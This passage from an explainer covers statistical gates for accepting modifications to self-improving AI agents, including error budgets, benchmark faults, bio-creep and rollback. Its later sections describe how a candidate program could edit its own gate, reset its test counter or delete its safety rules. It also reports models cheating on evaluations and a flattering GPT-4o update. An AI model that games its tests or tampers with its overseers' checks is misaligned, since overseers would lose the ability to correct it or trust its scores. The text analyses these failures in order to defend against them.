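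The system also decides after each test whether to create a new agent or to test an existing one on one more task, so it can quickly abandon agents that keep failing. At the end, it ranks agents by a cautious estimate of their success rate. With a 5% quantile, for example, an agent that solved 60 of 100 tasks gets an estimate of about 52%, but one that solved 3 of 3 gets only 47%.

On SWE-bench Verified, the system found a better agent than the Darwin Gödel Machine did, with 2.38 times less computing time. Wang and colleagues also prove that knowing the true long-term value of each agent's lineage would be enough to reproduce a Gödel machine's decisions. But the proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable and that searching for proofs uses no resources. The real system has only estimates from a limited number of tests, so it does not have the Gödel machine's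 guarantee.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents cannot change the human-written procedure that turns test results into instructions for the next modification. *Hyperagents* (2026) makes this procedure part of the code that agents can edit. It also extends the method to tasks other than programming, where a better score does not obviously indicate greater skill at modifying code.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the evaluators change as well. Its system divides the search into periods, each with a fixed evaluator. At the end of a period, a new evaluator can replace the old one only if it does better on a fixed set of examples with known answers. After a replacement, the system deletes every result that depended on the old evaluator, so that it never compares scores from different evaluators.

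On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, the resulting agent scored 82.1%, compared with 75.0% for a search with a fixed evaluator. The final test had only 28 tasks, so these scores correspond to 23 and 21 successes. Even if the new agent solved every task the other did and two more, an equally good agent would win both of those extra tasks by chance 25% of the time. On Polyglot, the scores of 71.7% and 69.9% correspond to 119 and 116 successes out of 166, and the probability in the equivalent case, with three extra tasks, is 12.5%. Neither difference would be statistically significant at the 5% level.

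The results for writing scientific papers have a different weakness, which is that they depend heavily on who is judging. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the papers from the new system and 21.8% of those from the fixed-evaluator search. With 100 papers from each, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the four reviewers individually accepted between 5% and 86% of the same papers.

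Iacob and colleagues report that the new system's mathematical proofs received an average grade of 4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a system designed by people. However, one of the three graders had evolved together with the new system. Without that grader, the new system's average falls to 4.03, against 4.08 for the human-designed one. This fits the survey by Chen and colleagues, which found that the evidence for self-improvement is strongest where a formal checker verifies the results and weakest where a model assesses itself.

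### When the score measures the wrong thing

A confidence level accounts for random sampling error, but not for faults in the test. If the test measures the wrong quantity, a larger sample only raises the confidence level of the gate's wrong decision.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI, the update had done well in standard evaluations and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests that decided the release measured flattery. A larger trial of the same kind could have made the case for release look even stronger, since people often like being flattered.

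Tests can also mark correct work as wrong. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because models often failed them. It found that at least 82 of the 138 (59.4%) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training. Another OpenAI audit that year found faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind.

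If a faulty test rejects the solutions of both p and q, it hides real gains. With 82 such tasks out of 500, a true gain of 2 points would be measured as about 1.7, and detecting it would require about 40% more tasks. If q has seen the expected solution in training and p has not, the fault favours q, and adding more tasks of the same kind will not correct the error. The 59.4% cannot be extrapolated to the other 362 tasks, because OpenAI did not choose the audited ones at random.

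Even with sound tasks, the evaluator has to decide what counts as a success. In June 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published three estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The model had cheated in some runs, and the estimate depended on how METR scored them. METR did not consider the figures robust.

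The way cheating is counted can reverse the verdict, as an invented example shows. Suppose that q solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30, while p solves 60 and never cheats, so p scores 60% however cheating is counted. If cheating counts as failure, q scores 50% and loses. If it counts as success, q scores 70% and wins. If the gate leaves out the 20 runs in which q cheated, q scores 50 out of 80, or 62.5%, and also wins. More data would not settle which result is right, because that depends on what the firm means by "better".

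A gate can apply a rule against cheating only if it detects the cheating. The results don't distinguish a candidate that did the intended work from one that obtained a high score without doing it. People or separate checks therefore have to examine some of the work itself, including successful runs. Wu and colleagues also require that candidates be unable to change the evaluator, the test data or the record of past tests. This prevents a candidate from rewriting its score, but not from exploiting a weakness in the test.

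## Accepting many modifications in a row

A firm that considers a new planner every week makes 52 decisions a year, and each planner it accepts becomes the incumbent that the next candidate has to beat. A gate that is good enough for one decision can fail over a year, because small losses can add up and a mistake that is unlikely in any one decision becomes likely over 52.

### Rising scores and falling performance

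In their Proposition 2, Moser and colleagues construct a sequence of programs in which every accepted modification raises the bounded score and lowers the true score. The true score is the number of tasks that a program eventually solves, and the bounded score is the number it solves within T steps. Take six tasks, numbered 0 to 5, and let T be 1,000. The initial program p₀ solves all six, but it idles for 1,001 steps before each answer. Each later program speeds up one task and gets another one wrong:

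| Program | Fast and right | Slow and right | Wrong | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | none | 0 to 5 | none | 0 | 6 |
| p₁ | 0 | 1 to 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| p₂ | 0, 1 | 2, 3 | 4, 5 | 2 | 4 |
| p₃ | 0, 1, 2 | none | 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 3 |

A gate that runs every task for 1,000 steps accepts all three changes, and each decision is correct by the bounded score. With 2k tasks, the same construction lowers the true score from 2k to k in k rounds. The construction needs no adversary, and none of its programs refers to the gate. The time limits that make bounded search reliable defeat the self-referential candidate, but they do not prevent the true score from falling in this way.

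The loss is limited, because a program that solves a task within 1,000 steps also solves it when there is no deadline, so the true score can never fall below the bounded score. The loss matters only if slower answers are useful. If a delivery round is useful only if it arrives within 1,000 steps, the bounded score measures exactly what the firm wants, and p₃ is the best of the four programs.

Moser and colleagues recommend keeping the short time limit for each round and occasionally re-evaluating with a longer one. With a limit of 2,000 steps, for example, the slow answers have time to finish, and the scores are 6, 5, 4 and 3. The firm can then go back to p₀ if it kept a copy and included it in the comparison. If it tests only p₃, it gets a score of 3 under both limits and doesn't notice the decline.

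No single longer limit is enough for every sequence. If the programs idle for 2,001 steps instead of 1,001, their scores are 0, 1, 2 and 3 under both limits. Losses can also build up between long evaluations. Moser and colleagues leave open how fast these losses can grow if the proposer adapts to the schedule.

### A budget for errors

Statistical tests add a different risk. If 40 useless candidates arrive in a row and each has a 5% chance of passing an independent test, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%.

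An error budget limits the risk for the whole sequence. One of the schedules that Wu and colleagues use divides a total allowance of 5% so that test number k may wrongly accept a candidate with probability

α_k = 0.05/[k(k + 1)].

If test k is allowed a 5%/[k(k + 1)] chance of wrongly accepting a candidate, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83%, the third 0.42% and the tenth about 0.045%. Since 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the first K shares add up to 5% · (1 − 1/(K + 1)), which is always below 5%. The probability of at least one wrong acceptance is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, so the gate has at least a 95% chance of never accepting a candidate that is no better than the incumbent, however many tests it runs. If it never does, and the definition of "better" stays the same, the incumbent's true average score never falls.

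The tests do not have to be independent, and the proposer may learn from earlier results, but each test must be valid given everything that happened before it. One way to ensure this is to fix the candidate before drawing fresh tasks. Failed and interrupted tests also use up the budget.

Stricter tests need more evidence. By the formula for paired tests, detecting a gain of 2 points with 80% power takes about 51,000 pairs in the first test, 82,000 in the tenth and 113,000 in the hundredth. This growth is slow, but a gate that cannot enlarge its samples becomes less and less likely to accept a real improvement. Wu and colleagues calculated how often their test would accept a candidate with an average gain of 0.1 when each observation is either +1 or −1. With at most 512 observations, it accepts this candidate 28.7% of the time at a 5% risk, but only 4.6% of the time at the risk allowed for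 the tenth test. A better test could raise that 4.6% to at most 14.6% with the same risk and sample size.

A firm that knows it will run 40 tests can instead give each one an equal share, 0.125%. This is stricter for the first five tests and more lenient after that.

Larger samples can make up for the shrinking shares of an error budget, so progress need not stop. Wu and colleagues prove that it does stop if there is a fixed limit on how strong the evidence from each test can be. Suppose that no set of test results is more than 1,000 times as likely with the actual candidate as with a useless one. The probability that test k accepts the candidate is then at most 1,000 times α_k. Since the shares α_k add up to at most 5%, the average number of acceptances is at most 1,000 × 5% = 50, however many tests are run.

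### What the budget achieved in experiments

Wu and colleagues published their method in October 2025 and tested it further in a 2026 revision. In one experiment, they modify a program that estimates the area under a curve by dividing it into intervals. The program has seven settings, from 8 to 64 intervals, and its score is the share of 36 functions for which its error is small enough. Each run starts at 16 intervals and includes 40 proposals to move up or down by one or two settings.

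Three of the gates screen each proposal on eight randomly drawn tasks. The simplest accepts whatever passes this screen. The other two follow it with a longer test of up to 1,024 tasks, either at a 5% risk every time or with the error budget. Over 2,000 runs with a permitted error of 0.001, the results were:

| Gate | Runs with at least one non-improving change | Average final score | Task pairs per run |
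|---|---|---|---|
| screen only | 76.5% | 75.82% | 320 |
| screen, then a test at 5% | 0% | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| screen, then a test within the error budget | 0% | 77.66% | 2,848 |
| reject everything | 0% | 47.22% | 0 |

In every run where the simplest gate accepted a non-improving change, it accepted at least one that made the program worse. Its average final score was still less than 2 points below the others, partly because a later proposal could move the program back to a better setting. Avoiding these mistakes took about nine times as many task pairs.

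The experiment supports longer tests, but not the error budget specifically, because testing every candidate at 5% worked just as well and required less testing. With a permitted error of 0.0001, the longer tests were also unnecessary. All three gates that accepted anything reached 60.96% without accepting a non-improving change, and the screen alone required the least testing.

In four sets of artificial runs, the budget reduced the share of runs that included a non-improving change to between 0.15% and 0.20%, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% when every test had a 5% risk. But it also led to lower final scores and higher costs in all four sets. In one set, the gate accepted an average of 5.03 improvements per run instead of 5.36. The mistakes the budget prevented were mostly harmless, since at least 98.7% of the reduction in faulty runs came from runs whose only mistakes were changes with no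 effect.

Wu and colleagues also used the method to train an image classifier. In 25,000 paired trials, the first candidate alone classified the image correctly 3,941 times and the incumbent alone 954 times, so the gate accepted the candidate and training continued from it. The next candidate had gained 0.43 points on the development images, but in the new comparison it alone was correct 401 times and the incumbent alone 405 times, so the gate rejected it. On separate images, the accepted change had raised accuracy from 65.4% to 77.4%, and the rejected one would have added only 0.04 points. This shows that the procedure can be carried out with a real learning system, but a single run cannot establish how often it makes mistakes.

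### Limiting the share of bad updates

A gate that must have a high probability of never making a mistake has to reject many improvements. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, propose a weaker requirement and a gate called TRUST designed to meet it. They define the false evolution rate as the expected share of accepted updates that lower the true score by at least a chosen tolerance. If the tolerance is 10 points and one of ten accepted updates loses 12 points, the share for that run is 10%. An update that loses 9 points does not count.

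Tolerating small losses makes useful updates easier to accept. By the rough formula for a single test at 5% risk, showing that a candidate with a gain of 2 points is better than the incumbent takes about 45,000 pairs. Showing that it does not lose 10 points takes about 1,250, because its true gain is 12 points from the limit instead of 2. However, a candidate that loses 2 points can also pass.

TRUST's budget also works differently, because each acceptance makes later tests more lenient. In the experiments, the limit on the false evolution rate was 30% over 30 rounds. If each round receives an equal share of 1%, the first test has a risk of 1%. After four acceptances, the risk can rise to 5%, because a mistake would then make up at most a fifth of the accepted updates. The test's expected contribution to the rate is still at most 5% ÷ 5 = 1%, so the total over 30 rounds stays within 30%.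 A language model shifts the budget towards candidates that look promising, but the guarantee holds even if it picks the wrong ones.

Gao and colleagues tested TRUST on agents that answer questions about texts or write programs. The agents could change their instructions, memory and working procedures, but not the underlying language model. The researchers ran each combination of three benchmarks and two models five times. In each round, the gate could use up to 40 tasks from a pool of 200. They compared TRUST with a greedy gate that accepted every candidate that scored higher than the incumbent on the sampled tasks.

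On average, 45.59% of the updates that the greedy gate accepted failed to improve the score on 300 separate tasks, compared with 2.78% for TRUST. In one run, the greedy gate accepted an instruction to consider, before finishing, whether a program would pass the problem's first example. The instruction raised the agent's score on the sampled tasks but lowered it on the separate ones.

The largest drop from an earlier score in each run averaged 0.05 points for TRUST and 4.96 for the greedy gate. Their final results differed much less. TRUST gained 24.8 points on average and the greedy gate gained 23.6, and the greedy gate finished ahead in two of the six combinations. The greedy gate made more mistakes, but it also accepted 38% to 60% of the candidates that were improvements, while TRUST accepted only 11% to 21%.

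Gao and colleagues also tested two gates that used the stricter kind of error budget from Wu and colleagues. Even with a total error allowance of 50%, one gate accepted nothing and the other accepted three updates across all 30 runs. The small samples explain much of this. With 40 tasks, the simple paired test would require a lead of about 32 points in the first round and 47 in the tenth.

The 2.78% is an experimental result. The theorem guarantees only that updates that lose at least 10 points make up no more than 30% of acceptances. The measured figure counts every update that failed to improve the score, and it comes from just two of the 30 runs. Gao and colleagues planted weaknesses in the initial agents, which made large improvements available early. Gains in a mature system may be too small to detect with 40 tasks.

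The theorem also assumes that TRUST makes a large enough allowance for reused tasks. Thirty rounds of 40 tasks use each of the 200 tasks about six times, and the proposer learns from the results, so a candidate may do better on these tasks than on new ones. TRUST raises its pass mark to allow for this. In the main experiments, the increase covered an advantage of up to 2 points.

Gao and colleagues give no method for calculating the right allowance from data. With no allowance, 23.3% of the updates accepted on one benchmark and model were not improvements. The share was 10% with the 2-point allowance and zero with 6 points. With so much reuse, the theorem's protection depends heavily on an assumption that nobody has verified for these agents.

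### Slow deterioration through "not worse" approvals

Regulators of medical software face a similar sequence of decisions. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* discusses this as "the update problem". Existing approval rules suit products that stay the same, such as drugs. If a regulator approves software that keeps learning, patients may face risks that develop after approval, but if it approves only a fixed version, they miss later improvements. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore wants manufacturers to include in their application an algorithmic change protocol, a plan for managing future changes.

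Wu and colleagues credit Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon with an early statistical study of such protocols, published in 2021. Feng and her co-authors examined "bio-creep", a gradual deterioration that can occur when each new version is allowed to be slightly worse than an approved one. They also found that approving good changes becomes harder as the error budget runs down.

Suppose a program detects 90% of cases of a disease, and a regulator accepts each new version if its detection rate is at most 2 percentage points lower than the previous version's. If every update loses 1 point, the regulator accepts them all, but after ten updates the program detects only 80% of cases. The regulator applied its rule correctly every time, so more accurate tests would not have prevented the decline.

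Comparing every version with the original would stop the decline at 88%, but if an early update had raised detection to 95%, later ones could still lower it to 88%. Comparing with the best version approved so far would raise the minimum to 93% in that case. These limits assume that the measurements are exact and that the patients stay similar. If the disease or the patients change, the regulator has to test the old version again on current cases.

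The guarantee for TRUST does not rule out this kind of deterioration, because TRUST compares each candidate with the current incumbent. Three accepted updates could lose 9 points each, 27 in total, without any of them counting towards the false evolution rate. Gao and colleagues account for such losses in a separate theorem that gives a lower limit on the final gain. Their experiments showed no comparable decline.

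### Modifying the gate

These guarantees assume that no candidate can change the gate. Suppose q raises the true score by 2 points but also contains a line that makes the gate accept everything from then on. The test measures only the score, so it can correctly show that q is an improvement. If the firm installs q with permission to edit the gate, the next candidate will be accepted without a test.

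A less obvious edit could reset the count of past tests. If the counter goes back to 1 just before the tenth test, the permitted risk rises from 0.045% to 2.5%, 55 times as high. Wu and colleagues prevent both edits by forbidding candidates to touch the evaluator or its records. Changing this protected part needs a separate justification, because a certificate issued under the old rules does not authorise it.

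A program that can rewrite all of its own code cannot provide this protection for itself. Zhang and colleagues showed that such a program can delete any safety rule in its code. This holds even if an internal evaluator rejects every attempt to do so, because the evaluator is part of the same code. One modification can replace the evaluator, and the next can delete the rule. A second evaluator guarding the first would have the same weakness.

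The proof shows which modifications are possible, but not which ones a particular program will make. It uses an evaluator that accepts everything, and a stricter one would block many of the steps. A planner whose modification procedure only ever changes a table of travel times, for example, will keep its safety rules indefinitely. Somebody would have to establish that the procedure is limited in this way, and check again if the procedure changed.

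Zhang and colleagues recommend a human veto over modifications, regular external audits, and keeping the gate physically and administratively separate from the system it controls. They overstate their case when they describe human and institutional oversight as the only natural boundary available at present, because their theorem also allows for a boundary in hardware or in the software that runs the program, though people still have to maintain such a boundary and decide when to change it.

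The gate does sometimes have to change, for instance because the old tasks have become too easy. Even an honest change can undo earlier progress. Suppose the firm begins with evaluator A and later replaces it with evaluator B:

| Program | Score under A | Score under B |
|---|---|---|
| p | 60 | 70 |
| q | 61 | 50 |
| r | 50 | 55 |

Under A, the gate accepts q as a replacement for p. After the change to B, it accepts r as a replacement for q. Each decision is correct under the evaluator in use at the time, but r is worse than p under both. The firm can avoid this outcome by keeping p and testing it again under B before accepting r.

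### Staged release and rollback

No gate catches every bad modification, but a firm can limit the damage by deploying a new program in stages. Moser and colleagues recommend combining staged deployment with other safeguards, such as a sandbox (an isolated environment for running a program). If the firm finds a fault, it can restore the old version. Such a rollback is a practical counterpart of a procedure that may revise its verdict.

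If the firm gives q 10 of its 1,000 daily orders for 30 days, while p handles the rest, the trial covers 300 orders. It is even less likely than a test on 3,000 orders to reveal a rare fault, such as sending the van down a flooded road once in 10,000 orders.

The small trial still limits the damage while it lasts. If each flood costs €50,000, the average loss is €1,500, compared with €150,000 if q had handled all 30,000 orders. But if the fault goes unnoticed, the firm will release q for every order, so monitoring has to continue after the full release. Monitoring works only if somebody can recognise a failure. A customer soon notices a missing parcel, but the firm may never notice that every round is slightly longer than necessary.

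A rollback requires a complete copy of the old version, including any settings and stored data it needs. When Wu and colleagues trained their image classifier, they saved the state of the training procedure as well as the network, so that training could resume from that point. The old version must also still work in the current environment. Restoring p's code is not enough if q has converted the order records to a format that p cannot read. Finally, q must not be able to disable the rollback or alter the stored copy, so both need the same protection as the gate.

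Going back is harder when later modifications build on the faulty one. If the firm accepts q in week 3 and discovers the fault in week 10, restoring the planner from week 2 also removes every improvement made since. Engineers can try adding them to the old planner, but they have to test them again, because a change that helped q may harm p. The faulty version may also have affected the data for later training, and restoring an old program does not clean those data.

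Wu and colleagues point out that restoring an earlier program does not recover the resources already used or the opportunities that a different choice might have offered. It also does not replenish the error budget, because the tests have already been run.

A rollback also cannot undo what the program has already done. The firm can reinstall p within minutes, but it cannot recover a van lost in a flood or make a customer's private address secret again after q has published it. Preventing such harm requires a check before the action takes effect, such as an output filter that rejects routes along flooded roads.
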